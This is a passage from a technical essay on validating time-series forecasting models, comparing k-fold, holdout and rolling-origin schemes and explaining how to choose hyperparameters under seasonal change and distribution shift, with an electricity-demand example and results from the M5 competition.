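If the errors are uncorrelated, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with L degrees of freedom. For L = 24, Q would then exceed 36.4 only 5% of the time, so a larger value suggests that the model has missed a pattern. In that case the k-fold score is probably too low, and the model needs improvement anyway, perhaps with more lags.

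The R function in Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar {forecast}* runs k-fold cross-validation on an autoregressive model and reports the scores along with a test for leftover correlation, which uses 24 lags by default. In their example, which uses five folds of a series of lynx trappings, the test's p-value is 0.45, showing no sign of leftover correlation. The root mean squared error averages 962 across the folds, with a standard deviation of 342, so a single fold would have been a poor guide to the average.

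Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a short series may not contain enough data to reveal a modest correlation.

The running example can meet the condition only for forecasts one day ahead, however good the model is. A forecast made on Monday for 28 days later misses all the surprises of those 28 days. Tuesday's forecast for the day after that misses 27 of the same surprises, so the two errors are bound to resemble each other. The example also isn't purely autoregressive, since it includes calendar waves. K-fold might still choose a good K and lambda for it, but the 2018 argument gives no assurance that it would.

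K-fold is also unsuitable for models that carry a state through the series, such as exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks. The state is a running summary that each new value updates. If a fold removes scattered days, the model has to carry its state across the gaps, which common implementations can't do properly. Hewamalage and colleagues consider rolling-origin evaluation the only feasible choice for such models. For other models, they prefer rolling-origin evaluation when the series is long, and k-fold when it is so short that the first rolling-origin fits would have almost no data.

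### When the series drifts

The theory behind k-fold also assumes a stationary series. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) compared 11 schemes for estimating forecast error on 62 real series with half-hourly, hourly or daily values. A statistical test classified 31 of the series as stationary and 31 as non-stationary. For each series, they used each scheme on the first 70% of the values to estimate a rule-based regression model's one-step-ahead error. They then refitted the model on that whole 70%, measured its actual error on the remaining 30%, and judged each scheme by how close its estimate came to the actual error.

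On the stationary series, shuffled k-fold had the best average rank, followed by repeated holdout. On the non-stationary series, shuffled k-fold was among the worst, while single and repeated holdout did best. The k-fold schemes tended to underestimate the error. The time-ordered schemes tended to overestimate it, as one would expect when models train on less data than the final model.

The 62 series are less varied than one might expect from so many. Nine of the 31 stationary series are aerospace stock prices from the same four years, and ten of the 31 non-stationary series come from one set of air-quality measurements in an Italian city. The published version, *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* (2020), expanded the study to 174 series and kept the main recommendations of blocked k-fold for stationary series and repeated holdout for the rest.

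Two of the series that count as stationary are electricity loads, one from Australia and one from a hospital, and both cover less than three months. A four-year demand series that includes growth and changing heating systems belongs with the non-stationary half.

Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in this work did not handle non-stationarity, so their forecasts may have been poor whatever the validation scheme. They also point out that the right scheme depends on the kind of change. If a series has a steady trend, the analyst can remove it, forecast it separately and use k-fold on what remains. If the level jumps after the end of the data, no scheme can detect it in advance, and even rolling-origin evaluation will badly underestimate the error.

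Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, used artificial series to study each kind of change separately. Each series followed an autoregression of up to five lags, with one feature that changed over time. Schnaubelt used 1,000 series of 10,000 values for each kind of change. Each validation scheme estimated a model's R² from the first 80% of a series, and Schnaubelt compared this estimate with the R² on the last 20%.

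The table shows the typical size of the estimation errors for linear regression, in percentage points of R², calculated as the square roots of the study's mean squared errors. The sliding window here used 40% of the data for training, and the expanding window started with 40%.

| Scheme | Nothing changes | Coefficients shrink by 10% | Coefficients follow a sine curve | Mean jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
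| Last 10% as holdout | 3.0 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Last 30% as holdout | 2.1 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Expanding window | 1.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Sliding window | 1.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 10.6 |
| Shuffled k-fold | 1.8 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 16.1 |
| Blocked k-fold | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 10.6 |

When the process generating the data doesn't change, k-fold is slightly better than the rolling-origin schemes and clearly better than a small holdout. It is still better when the coefficients follow a sine curve, because the past then covers much of what will happen in the future. It falls behind when the coefficients shrink steadily. Jumps in the mean hurt shuffled k-fold most, because its training rows come from every past level of the series, including the level around each validation row, whereas the test period may be at a new level.

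Schnaubelt explains the results with an approximation for an autoregression with one lag. Leaving out a correction for change within the training window, it is

R² ≈ φ_v² − (φ_v − φ_t)² − (1 − φ_t²)/n

where φ_t is the true coefficient at the time of the training data, φ_v is the coefficient at the time of the validation data, and n is the number of training rows. The first term is the best R² that any model could reach. The second is the loss from having learned an outdated coefficient, and the third is the loss from having limited data. K-fold keeps the third term small. Time-ordered schemes accept a larger third term to get validation data that look more like the test period.

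Suppose the coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.54 over the whole series. It averages about 0.576 over the first 80% and 0.546 over the last 20%, so the best possible R² drops from 0.33 to 0.30. Using the outdated coefficient lowers R² by only another 0.03², or about 0.001. K-fold on the first 80% would therefore overstate the final R² by about three percentage points, almost entirely because the series has become harder to predict. In the simulations with shrinking coefficients, shuffled k-fold was too optimistic by 3.2 points on average and the last-10% holdout by 0.8.

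The best scheme also depended on how fast the coefficients shrank. With 10,000 values, all the schemes except the small holdout did about equally well when the decline was below about 6%. Rolling-origin schemes were best between 6% and 18%, and above that the last 10% alone gave the best estimate. With a decline of 10% and fewer than 2,000 values, blocked k-fold and its relatives were best again, because the limited data then caused more error than the drift did. The running example has 1,461 values, so drift alone is not a reason to rule out k-fold for it.

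Schnaubelt repeated the comparison on real data, using daily returns from 1990 to 2015 for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US stocks. The models predicted whether a stock would beat the median stock that day. On average, every scheme underestimated the error. For a random forest, shuffled k-fold was off by about 1.04 percentage points, and a rolling-origin scheme that scores each model on all the later data was off by 0.53.

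Schnaubelt describes the differences between k-fold and time-ordered schemes as about 10% of the overall error estimate. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, since half a point is only about 1% of an error rate near 46%. But half a point is about an eighth of the four points by which typical models of this kind beat a coin toss, which is the comparison that matters to a trader.

### Estimating the error and picking the winner are different jobs

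All of these experiments measure how close a scheme's estimate comes to the true error of one model. An analyst choosing K and lambda needs to know which candidate has the lowest error, and a badly biased scheme can still identify it. Suppose three settings have true errors of 100, 104 and 110, and a scheme gives estimates of 85, 89 and 95. It underestimates all three errors by 15 but ranks the settings correctly.

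In 2021 Cerqueira and colleagues measured this second ability directly. They took 3,111 series, most of them daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, and applied each scheme to the first 70% of every series to choose among 50 candidate models. The candidates were different settings of 11 learning methods, all forecasting one step ahead. The researchers then used the last 30% to find which candidate was best.

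The schemes found the best candidate only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for picking at random. But the chosen candidate was usually almost as good as the best one. The median selection regret across the series, which is the extra test error of the chosen candidate compared with the best one available, was between 0.28% and 0.58%. Every scheme had much higher regret on some series. The low median regret may also be partly because many of the 50 candidates were almost equally good.

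| Scheme | Regret, all series | Series under 1,000 values | Series over 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |
| Repeated holdout | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
| Expanding window | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
| Sliding window | 0.34% | 1.70% | 0.28% |
| Shuffled k-fold | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Blocked k-fold | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| Blocked k-fold with a gap | 0.30% | 1.28% | 0.26% |

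Single holdout was the worst scheme in every column. The differences between the other schemes are small compared with the spread across series, and Cerqueira and colleagues treat them as negligible. Shuffled k-fold did about as well as the rest at choosing a model, although it was the least accurate scheme for estimating errors on the 174 series of the 2020 study. Under every scheme, regret was four to six times as large on the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values as on the longer ones.

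They also tried ranking the candidates within each fold and averaging the ranks instead of the errors, so that one fold with very large errors, such as one covering a record cold spell, wouldn't determine the choice by itself. This made little difference overall.

Breaking the time order does less harm to the ranking because much of the bias is common to all the candidates. In the example with the shrinking coefficient, k-fold was about three points too optimistic because the series became less predictable. That change affects every candidate, so most of the resulting bias cancels out when the analyst compares them.

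Random variation from one period to another doesn't cancel in this way, which makes a single holdout less reliable than several. Suppose setting A is truly 1% better than setting B, but the measured difference between them varies from period to period with a standard deviation of 3%. If the variation follows a normal distribution, B will look better 37% of the time with one validation period and 16% of the time with the average of nine independent periods. Real periods are rarely independent, so the gain from averaging is usually smaller.

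This also explains why holdout can be among the best schemes in the 2019 study and the worst in the 2021 one. The newest block of data resembles the test period most, which helps to estimate the error. But it is only one block, so its peculiarities can easily reverse the ranking of two close candidates. Schnaubelt likewise advises that low bias matters most for measuring a model's error and low variance for choosing a model. In the stock experiment, shuffled k-fold estimates had the largest bias but varied less than those from the last-10% holdout.

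The bias cancels only if it is similar for all the candidates. In the icebreaker study from the previous section, a random split overstated the accuracy of the decision trees so much that they overtook the linear models. The candidates in the 2021 comparison forecast only one step ahead, so no two rows shared a target. In the running example, neighbouring rows share nearly all their target days, which favours a large K when the rows are shuffled. The reassuring results for shuffled k-fold therefore probably don't carry over. Blocked k-fold with a gap avoids most of this problem, and the evidence for it is at least as good as the evidence for shuffled k-fold.

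Some evidence on longer horizons comes from economics. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, forecast five US economic variables at five horizons over almost 40 years. They compared models that differed in one feature at a time, including the method of choosing hyperparameters. K-fold cross-validation and the BIC, a formula that penalises extra coefficients, led to better forecasts on average than the other methods, which included time-ordered validation. They recommend standard k-fold to anyone who tunes by cross-validation.

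This result goes well beyond the cases the 2018 argument covers, since many of the models used inputs other than past values and most of the forecasts reached more than one month ahead. But it is an average over many models and variables. The economists had also converted trending series into growth rates before validation, which removes one of the main kinds of drift.

### Using whole years as folds

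In the running example, the three whole years before the test period make better blocks than ten blocks of 110 days, each of which covers only one season. If a candidate did well in the winter blocks and badly in the summer ones, the difference might just reflect which months had more data around them.

An expanding window would fit each candidate on 2022 and validate it on 2023, then fit it on 2022 and 2023 and validate it on 2024. That takes two fits per candidate and covers two winters instead of one. But the first fit uses only one year of data, so a candidate with a large K will overfit that year and look worse than it would with more data. Blocked k-fold would hold out each of the three years in turn and train on the other two, with gaps at the boundaries. It covers three winters and gives every fit the same amount of data, but two of the three fits use data from after the held-out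 year.

Steady growth shows what the extra periods can cost. At a very high lambda the model forecasts roughly the average of its training period. If demand grows by 2% a year and the analyst finally refits on all of 2022 to 2024, that forecast will be about 4% too low in 2025, which adds 16 to the mean squared error, measured in squared percentage points. The validation schemes charge the same candidate much less:

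| Scheme | Error in the level, by validation year | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout on 2024 | 3% | 9 |
| Expanding window | 2% in 2023, 3% in 2024 | 6.5 |
| Blocked k-fold by year | 3% in 2022, none in 2023, 3% in 2024 | 6 |

K-fold doesn't penalize the high-lambda model in the middle year, because the average of 2022 and 2024 is about right for 2023. All three schemes therefore make strong shrinkage look safer than it is, especially the two with more validation periods. The expanding window is hardly better than k-fold here, even though it never trains on future data.

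However, the analyst can easily remove the growth by estimating the trend from the training rows of each split, subtracting it before fitting and adding it back to the forecasts. The two or three validation years then differ mostly in their weather, and averaging over them makes the choice of K and lambda less likely to depend on one mild winter.

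## Why validation data should resemble test data, and how to arrange it

Averaging over several validation periods doesn't help if they all differ from the test period in the same way, such as when they all cover summers and the test period covers a winter. No two periods are exactly alike, though, so the analyst needs to know which differences can lead to a bad choice of model.

### Which differences matter

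Let V(s) be the validation error of a setting s, T(s) its test error, and D(s) = T(s) − V(s) the difference between them. The analyst picks the setting with the lowest validation error. Call it "chosen", and call the setting with the lowest test error "best". The selection regret is then

T(chosen) − T(best) = [V(chosen) − V(best)] + [D(chosen) − D(best)]

The first bracket can't be positive, because no setting has a lower validation error than the chosen one. So

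regret ≤ D(chosen) − D(best)

If moving from the validation period to the test period raises every setting's error by the same amount, the right-hand side is zero and so is the regret. In that case, an analyst can validate on a calm year, test on a volatile one and still choose well. Regret arises only when the move raises the chosen setting's error more than it raises the best setting's error.

Suppose the analyst compares a heavy and a light ridge penalty. The heavy penalty flattens the model's yearly curve and weakens its response to a cold week, but this matters little in summer. With the light penalty, the model follows winter demand more closely, but it also follows some of the noise in summer.

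| Setting | Summer error | Winter error | D, from summer to winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Light penalty | 7 | 8 | 1 |

An analyst who validates on summer days picks the heavy penalty. On a winter test, the model's error is 10 when it could have been 8, which is 25% worse. The regret is 2, below the bound of 4 − 1 = 3, because the heavy penalty was ahead by 1 in validation. If a disturbance added 5 to both winter errors, the regret would still be 2.

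The validation and test periods don't have to match exactly. If a share w of the days are in winter, the average error is 6 + 4w with the heavy penalty and 7 + w with the light one, so the light penalty is better whenever w is above one third. Validation data with 40% winter days would therefore lead to choosing the light penalty, which is also the right choice for a test period with 90% winter days.

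The analyst could also choose a separate setting for each season. Over a year that is half winter and half summer, using the light penalty throughout gives an average error of 7.5. Using the light penalty in winter and the heavy one in summer lowers it to 7, but each choice is then based on half as much validation data.

D can't be calculated before the test because it depends on the test errors. Part of it is also due to chance, especially when the validation period is short. The inequality is still useful for planning because it points to the features of a period that affect some settings more than others.

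### Four kinds of mismatch

Season, including holidays, is the most obvious of these features. A validation period without Christmas can't show which settings give accurate forecasts for a week when factories and offices close.

Validation forecasts must also have the same horizon and model age as test forecasts. Yesterday's demand predicts tomorrow's demand well but demand in four weeks poorly, so a low lambda, which gives recent values more influence, tends to suit short horizons. If the analyst validates one-day-ahead forecasts but needs forecasts up to 28 days ahead, the chosen lambda will probably be too low.

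A model's age is the time since its last fit. In the earlier example with 2% yearly growth and a very high lambda, the forecasts for 2025 were about 4% too low after a refit on 2022 to 2024. Without that refit, they would be about 5% too low, which would raise the squared error from this source from 16 to 25. A setting that follows recent demand loses much less accuracy in either case. Refitting on the same schedule in validation as in the test and in later use keeps the model's age comparable across all three.

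The essay *Train, validate and test partitions for out-of-time performance take planning and thought* describes a common mistake, in which the analyst keeps 2018 for testing but validates on random rows from 2015 to 2017, the same years the training data comes from. The test then measures how well the model predicts a later year, but the analyst chose the model based on how well it predicted rows from the training years.

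A third mismatch is a change of regime. Suppose electricity prices jump in October 2024 and households cut their use by a tenth. The yearly curve predicted demand reliably before the jump, but afterwards settings that let recent demand lower the forecast do better. Only the last three months of the validation year show this, so the analyst can give those months more weight when comparing settings. If there is too little data since the shock to do that, an older shock may work instead, such as the lockdowns of spring 2020, if the data go back that far.

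The last mismatch, in the mix of series, arises when one model serves many customers, shops or regions. Thomas describes a competition to identify fish species from pictures taken on fishing boats. The test pictures came from boats not in the training data, so the validation pictures should also come from boats the model hasn't seen. For forecasting, Berthelier and colleagues divide their data by date and by customer. They train on one group of customers and use three validation sets: the same customers at later dates, new customers at the training dates, and new customers at later dates. An analyst can choose the set that matches the planned use.

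*Streamlined Framework for Agile Forecasting Model Development towards Efficient Inventory Management* (2023) compared 3,000 configurations each of a tree-based model and a neural network. On sales data from the retailer Walmart, the configurations that did best in time-ordered validation did not do best on the test data. Configurations chosen by combining time-ordered validation with k-fold cross-validation worked well on the test data of every data set in the study.

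### The latest data or the same season

When the validation period is shorter than a year, the analyst often has to choose between recent data and data from the right season.

Thomas recommends using the latest training data for validation in a competition on grocery sales in Ecuador. The training data ended on 15 August 2017 and the test data covered 16 to 31 August, so the natural validation period was 1 to 15 August. The shops, products, prices and season hardly changed between the two halves of the month.

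The same rule is riskier for an electricity forecaster choosing settings at the end of March 2025 for use in April. The latest 28 days are all in March, when many homes still need heating. The weather in April 2024 is a better match, but more heat pumps have been installed since then. The holidays also differ. Easter Sunday fell on 31 March in 2024 and on 20 April in 2025, so April 2024 contained only Easter Monday, while April 2025 contained the whole long weekend. A validation window from a year earlier should therefore match the holidays as well as the dates.

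The regret inequality implies that the better validation window is the one that differs from the test period in ways that change the ranking of the settings less. For a test period in January or July, when neighbouring months are much alike, that is probably the latest window. For one in April, October or December, it is probably the same weeks of an earlier year, unless something important has changed since. Steady growth isn't a strong reason to prefer recent data, because the analyst can subtract the trend before fitting.

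Validating on the whole year just before the test, as with 2024 and 2025 in the running example, avoids having to choose between recent data and data from the right season, because that year is the most recent and covers every season. It also leaves one less year of data for fitting, at least until the final refit. A compromise that holds out less data is to average the error over a few short windows, some recent and some from the same season as the test.

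An analyst with a long history of data can also test the rules by using each one to choose settings at the end of every past March, then comparing how well those settings forecast April. Four years of one series give too few trials to show which rule is better, but a retailer with four years of data on thousands of products could learn something from the test.

### What leading M5 entrants did

In the 2020 M5 competition, 5,507 teams forecast the daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores up to 28 days ahead. The test period ran from 23 May to 19 June 2016 and included Memorial Day, the NBA basketball finals and part of Ramadan. The 28 days before it had none of these events but included Passover, Orthodox Easter, Cinco de Mayo and Mother's Day.

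*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes how the five winners validated their models. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (Nasios and Vogklis, 2023) describes the approach of the team that came 21st.

| Final rank | Validation data | Includes the same weeks of 2015? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last four 28-day windows | No |
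| 2 | Last four 28-day windows | No |
| 3 | Last fourteen 28-day windows | Yes, as one window of fourteen |
| 4 | Last five 28-day windows | No |
| 5 | 500 random days | Probably some of the days |
| 21 | Last two 28-day windows and one from a year earlier | Yes, as one window of three |

The third window used by Nasios and Vogklis ran from 25 May to 21 June 2015. It began 364 days before the test period, so the weekdays lined up, and both periods contained Memorial Day, the NBA finals and the start of Ramadan. They tuned their models on the average score over the three windows and then refitted them on all the data. They say the main benefit was that their final forecasts needed no further adjustment, whereas the teams in second and fifth place multiplied theirs by correction factors.

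The winner looked at both the average and the spread of the errors across the four windows. Models that used their own forecasts as inputs were more accurate on average but less consistent than models that didn't, so the winner combined the two kinds.

These results show that recent windows can be good enough to win at a 28-day horizon. They don't show that recency matters more than season, because the entrants also used different models, and nobody reran one team's method with another team's windows. Makridakis and colleagues write that the vast majority of the top 50 used at least the last four windows, but they obtained descriptions from only 17 of those teams. The winners of the parallel competition on forecasting uncertainty seem to have validated differently, since *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees* (Lainder and Wolfinger, 2022) lists purged k-fold cross-validation among its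 subjects.

Many teams did not select their best forecasts for the final ranking. 415 teams beat the best of the organisers' benchmark methods with the forecasts they selected, but 672 would have done so with the best forecasts they had submitted. Makridakis and colleagues think this is probably because validation scores were misleading. Some of the gap would exist even with perfect validation, because a team's best submission in hindsight owes part of its score to luck.

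### A university building in winter

*Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate D for real models. The models forecast the hourly electricity use of a teaching building in Delft one day ahead. The validation period was the 90 days from 4 November 2023 to 2 February 2024, and the test period was the following 57 days, up to 30 March. In both periods, models that needed fitting were refitted every day on the previous 365 days, so their age was the same in each.

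The table shows root mean squared errors in kilowatt-hours for six of the eleven models. TimesFM is a neural network that Google pretrained on many other time series, and XGBoost combines decision trees. "Extra inputs" are calendar, schedule and weather data, plus two past values.

| Model | Validation error | Test error | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0, past use only | 28.64 | 32.45 | 3.81 |
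| XGBoost | 28.76 | 31.11 | 2.35 |
| TimesFM 3.0, extra inputs | 28.90 | 30.26 | 1.36 |
| Prophet, extra inputs | 32.16 | 34.22 | 2.06 |
| Ridge regression | 35.69 | 37.87 | 2.18 |
| TimesFM 2.5, past use only | 36.26 | 31.85 | −4.41 |

Vasulkar and colleagues used the validation period to choose each model's settings, then reported results for all the models. A building manager who had also used it to choose between the models would have chosen TimesFM 3.0 with past use only, which came fourth in the test. The regret is 2.19 kilowatt-hours, or 7%, and the bound on it is 3.81 − 1.36 = 2.45. The test period was harder for most of these models but much easier for TimesFM 2.5, which rose from sixth place to third.

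Holidays account for much of the difference between the two versions of TimesFM 3.0 in the test. The version without extra inputs had a lower error on workdays (23.0 against 26.0) and weekends (29.3 against 31.7), but a far higher one on holidays (53.7 against 39.5). On these figures, the extra inputs lower the overall error once holidays make up more than about 10% of the days. Holidays made up 19% of the test period and 20% of the whole record, so their share is worth matching in the validation period. The share of holidays may not explain the whole reversal, since the validation period included Christmas, and errors during one closure may differ from those during another.

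The reversal among the top models may also be partly due to chance. The regret of the same choice is only 0.04 kilowatt-hours when measured by mean absolute error, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two TimesFM 3.0 versions runs from about −2.7 to 2.1.

Another result in the study is harder to explain as a near tie. The study combined TimesFM 2.5 with ridge regression in two ways. When ridge regression made the first forecast and TimesFM predicted its errors, the validation error was 31.66, compared with 36.26 for TimesFM alone and 36.30 for the reverse combination. The order reversed in the test, where the errors were 34.91, 31.85 and 31.44 respectively. Choosing by validation error would therefore have given a test error 11% above the lowest of the three. TimesFM 2.5 used only the previous four weeks of data, so the Christmas closure may have raised its error more than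 that of ridge regression, which had the holiday dates as an input.

The study also ran TimesFM 3.0 with extra inputs over almost the whole record and compared it with a simple rule that repeats last week's values. In September 2023, the mean absolute errors were 12.2 for TimesFM and 12.7 for the simple rule. In December 2023, they were 20.5 and 38.9. A manager who validated only in September might have concluded that the simple rule was good enough.

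These monthly errors allow a small comparison between validating on the most recent months and validating on the same months a year earlier. In the test period, TimesFM's error was 15.3 kilowatt-hours lower than the simple rule's. The difference was 18.1 in the validation period just before the test and about 15.9 in February and March 2023. The year-earlier months therefore gave the better estimate of the difference between the models, but the recent period gave a much better estimate of TimesFM's own error. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and in early 2023 TimesFM had only five to seven months of earlier data.

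### Giving some validation days more weight

An analyst who can't get a validation period with the right mix of days can reweight the one available. The weight of each validation day is its density in the test period divided by its density in the validation period:

w(x) = density of x in the test period / density of x in the validation period

Here x describes the day, for example by its season. The analyst multiplies each validation day's loss by its weight and averages the results. A kind of day that is twice as common in the test period as in the validation period counts double. The average therefore estimates the test error, provided that days with the same x are equally hard to forecast in both periods.

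Suppose 20% of 100 validation days are winter days, against 80% of the test days. A winter day gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a summer day gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With the errors from the earlier example:

| Setting | Unweighted validation error | Weighted validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| Light penalty | 7.2 | 7.8 |

The light penalty is the right choice for this test, and it has the lower weighted error, although the heavy penalty has the lower unweighted error. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the use of such weights in cross-validation to a 2007 paper by Sugiyama and colleagues, who showed that the weights remove the bias caused by a change in the inputs.

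The price is a noisier estimate, because 20 winter days now carry 80% of the weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, this is 100² / (20 × 16 + 80 × 0.0625) = 10,000/325, or about 31. The 100 weighted days carry about as much information as 31 unweighted days.

Weakening the weights recovers some of the effective sample size. The analyst can raise each weight to a power between 0 (no reweighting) and 1 (full reweighting). With a power of one half, the weights become 2 and 0.5, winter days carry half the total weight, and the effective sample size rises to 64. The errors are then 8 for the heavy penalty and 7.5 for the light one, so the light penalty is still correctly chosen. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses such an exponent for weights used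 in fitting a model. The best exponent depends on things the analyst doesn't know, including how severe the shift is and how noisy the data are.

Large weights can also lead validation to choose too strong a penalty. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, found that this happened for most of the data sets they drew, even though the weighted error is correct on average. In the seasonal example, it could happen if only 2% of days were winter days and the analyst drew 30 days at random. The sample would contain no winter days 55% of the time, and validation would then choose the heavy penalty whatever the weights. Occasional samples with several winter days would keep the weighted error correct on average, but validation would still choose the heavy penalty for most samples.

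*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the problem with a control variate, a correction term whose true average is known. Cross-validation selected better hyperparameters with this correction than with the weights alone.

Weighting cannot make up for a kind of day that is missing from the validation period. If the period contains only summer days, there are no winter days to give more weight, so the analyst has to find other data.

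### Measuring how different two periods are

When x is just the season, the analyst can find the weights by counting days. With many inputs, training a classifier to tell the two periods apart is easier. The analyst labels each validation row 0 and each test row 1, fits a model to predict the label from the inputs, and checks it on held-out rows. Kaggle competitors call this adversarial validation. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the inputs of the two periods look alike. If it does well, the inputs it relies on show where the periods differ.

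The classifier's output also gives the weights. If p(x) is the predicted probability that a row comes from the test period,

w(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x)) × (number of validation rows / number of test rows)

With 100 days in each period, a winter day in the example has p = 80/(80 + 20) = 0.8, which gives a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, as before.

*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) estimated weights in this way, using logistic regression on the inputs, their squares and their products. It attributes the poor results of weighted models mainly to small effective sample sizes, and less to errors in estimating the weights. Selecting a few inputs before estimating the weights raised the effective sample size and improved the results. For electricity demand, this suggests weighting by season and type of day and leaving out most other inputs.

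If the date is one of the inputs, the classifier can separate the periods perfectly, but that result isn't informative. When demand grows steadily, its recent level can separate them almost as well. The rows held out to check the classifier should be whole blocks of days, because neighbouring rows share most of their values. Even a real difference between the periods may be harmless, since the classifier doesn't measure whether it affects the ranking of the settings.

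Another approach is to calculate a distance between the two sets of inputs. The energy distance compares the typical gap between days from different periods with the typical gaps within each period:

squared energy distance = 2 × average gap between X and Y − average gap between X and X′ − average gap between Y and Y′

The difference between two periods can be measured by doubling the average gap between a random day from one and a random day from the other, then subtracting the average gap between two random days within each period. Suppose 80% of the days in one period are winter days, compared with 20% in the other, and the gap is 1 if only one of the two days is in winter and 0 otherwise. The difference is then 2 × 0.68 − 0.32 − 0.32 = 0.72. It would be 0 if both periods had the same share of winter days.

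Berthelier and colleagues found that, in the original electricity data, the energy distance was 7.09 between the training and test periods and 57.16 between two groups of customers. An analyst who plans to serve new customers should therefore worry more about the mix of customers than about the dates. However, the distances depend on the units. Rescaling all the electricity data by one overall mean and spread reduced them to 0.05 and 0.42.

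A smaller distance between the periods doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Rescaling each input window separately gave a distance of 0.64, compared with 0.05 for overall rescaling. Yet 24-hour forecasts for the same customers at later dates had a lower mean squared error with separate rescaling (8.52) than with overall rescaling (20.56).

Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, measure the mismatch by how much the forecasts of different models disagree in each period. This is closer to what matters for choosing a setting, because the root mean squared errors of two settings over any set of days can't differ by more than the root mean squared difference between their forecasts. If two settings' forecasts for the next 28 days are within 1 gigawatt-hour of each other every day, picking the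 worse setting raises the root mean squared error by at most 1 gigawatt-hour. The analyst can compare the forecasts at the forecast origin, before any outcome is known.

### What matching can't repair

All these methods compare inputs, so they can't detect or correct a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. If homes switch to heat pumps, giving the freezing days of 2024 more weight makes the validation period look as cold as the test period, but demand on those days still reflects the old heating systems. Huang and colleagues make the same point with a bound on the error in a new period. One term in the bound measures how far the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Estimating it requires outcomes from the new period, and for a 28-day forecast the last of these arrive four weeks after the forecast is made.

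The analyst may match the validation period to the test period using only facts that were available before the test period began. These include the calendar, announced tariff changes, planned closures and the list of customers the model will serve. Giving cold validation days more weight because January 2025 turned out to be very cold would be leakage, but matching to the average weather of the previous twenty Januaries is fine.

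An analyst can easily break this rule by accident when using adversarial validation. Competition organisers often publish the test inputs in advance, so entrants can train a classifier on them. In the running example, however, the fourteen recent values in a test row are also outcomes of earlier test forecasts. A classifier trained on them would let the test outcomes influence the choice of K and lambda, so the analyst should give it only the calendar inputs.

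## Whether the newest data should train the model or validate it

If the analyst validates on 2024, fits the coefficients on 2022 and 2023, and doesn't refit them afterwards, the model that starts forecasting in January 2025 reflects none of the heat pumps that households installed during 2024. Training on 2024 avoids this, but then the analyst has to choose K and lambda on an older year, which probably resembles 2025 less. The interval between the end of the training data and the start of the test period is called the training lag.

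### An experiment on time-stamped tables

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They used TabReD, a benchmark of eight tables with dated rows, on which models predict, for example, house prices, loan defaults or grocery delivery times. TabReD's own split trains on the oldest rows, validates on newer ones and tests on the newest. The validation rows determine the hyperparameters and, for neural networks, when training stops.

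Cai and Ye rearranged only the rows from before the test period. When they assigned those rows to training and validation at random, the scores of eleven models improved by 2.17% on average, even though a random split ignores time order.

To find out why, they compared four layouts on three of the models, keeping the numbers of training and validation rows the same across layouts. The gains below are averages over the three models.

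| Data before the test period, oldest first | Gain over the first layout |
|---|---|
| Training, validation, unused | – |
| Training, unused, validation | 0.59% |
| Validation, training, unused | 1.30% |
| Unused, training, validation | 2.21% |

The first two layouts have the same training rows. In the first, validation comes right after training, so the validation rows differ less from the training rows than the test rows do. Cai and Ye call this validation bias. The second layout reduces it by validating on later rows, which improved performance by 0.59%. Moving the training rows closer to the test period while keeping the late validation rows added another 1.62 percentage points. Validating on rows from before the training data instead of after it reduced the improvement by 0.91 points, less than the 1.62 points added by the later training rows.

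They therefore recommend training on everything up to the test period and validating on older rows that are about as far from the training data as the test rows are. Across the eleven models, this improved scores by 2.18% over TabReD's split, practically the same improvement as the random split gave.

It was also more stable: the standard deviation of the scores between runs rose by 17% on average, compared with 154% for the random split. Two of the eleven models, XGBoost and LightGBM, account for almost two thirds of the 154%, but the median increases also differ (9% compared with 75%). Some of the random split's extra variation comes from using three different random draws.

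The benefit of a shorter training lag depended heavily on the data. In the detailed scores, house prices account for about three quarters of the 1.62-point average gain, and a table of shop offers accounts for nearly all the rest. The rows in these two tables are spread most unevenly over time. On the weather table, which has a clear yearly cycle, training on later rows made predictions 0.6% to 1.2% worse. Electricity demand has a similar cycle, so the average gain may be a poor guide for electricity forecasters.

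### What carries over to forecasting

The random split worked for house sales, which are separate events, but it causes leakage in the running example because rows of lagged demand overlap.

Validating on older data is possible, though. The analyst could train on 2023 and 2024 and validate on 2022, leaving out the first 41 rows after 2022 to avoid overlaps. Take the earlier case of 2% yearly growth and a lambda so high that the model forecasts roughly its training average:

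| Layout | Error in the level, validation | Error in the level, test |
|---|---|---|
| Train on 2022–2023, validate on 2024 | 3% | 5% |
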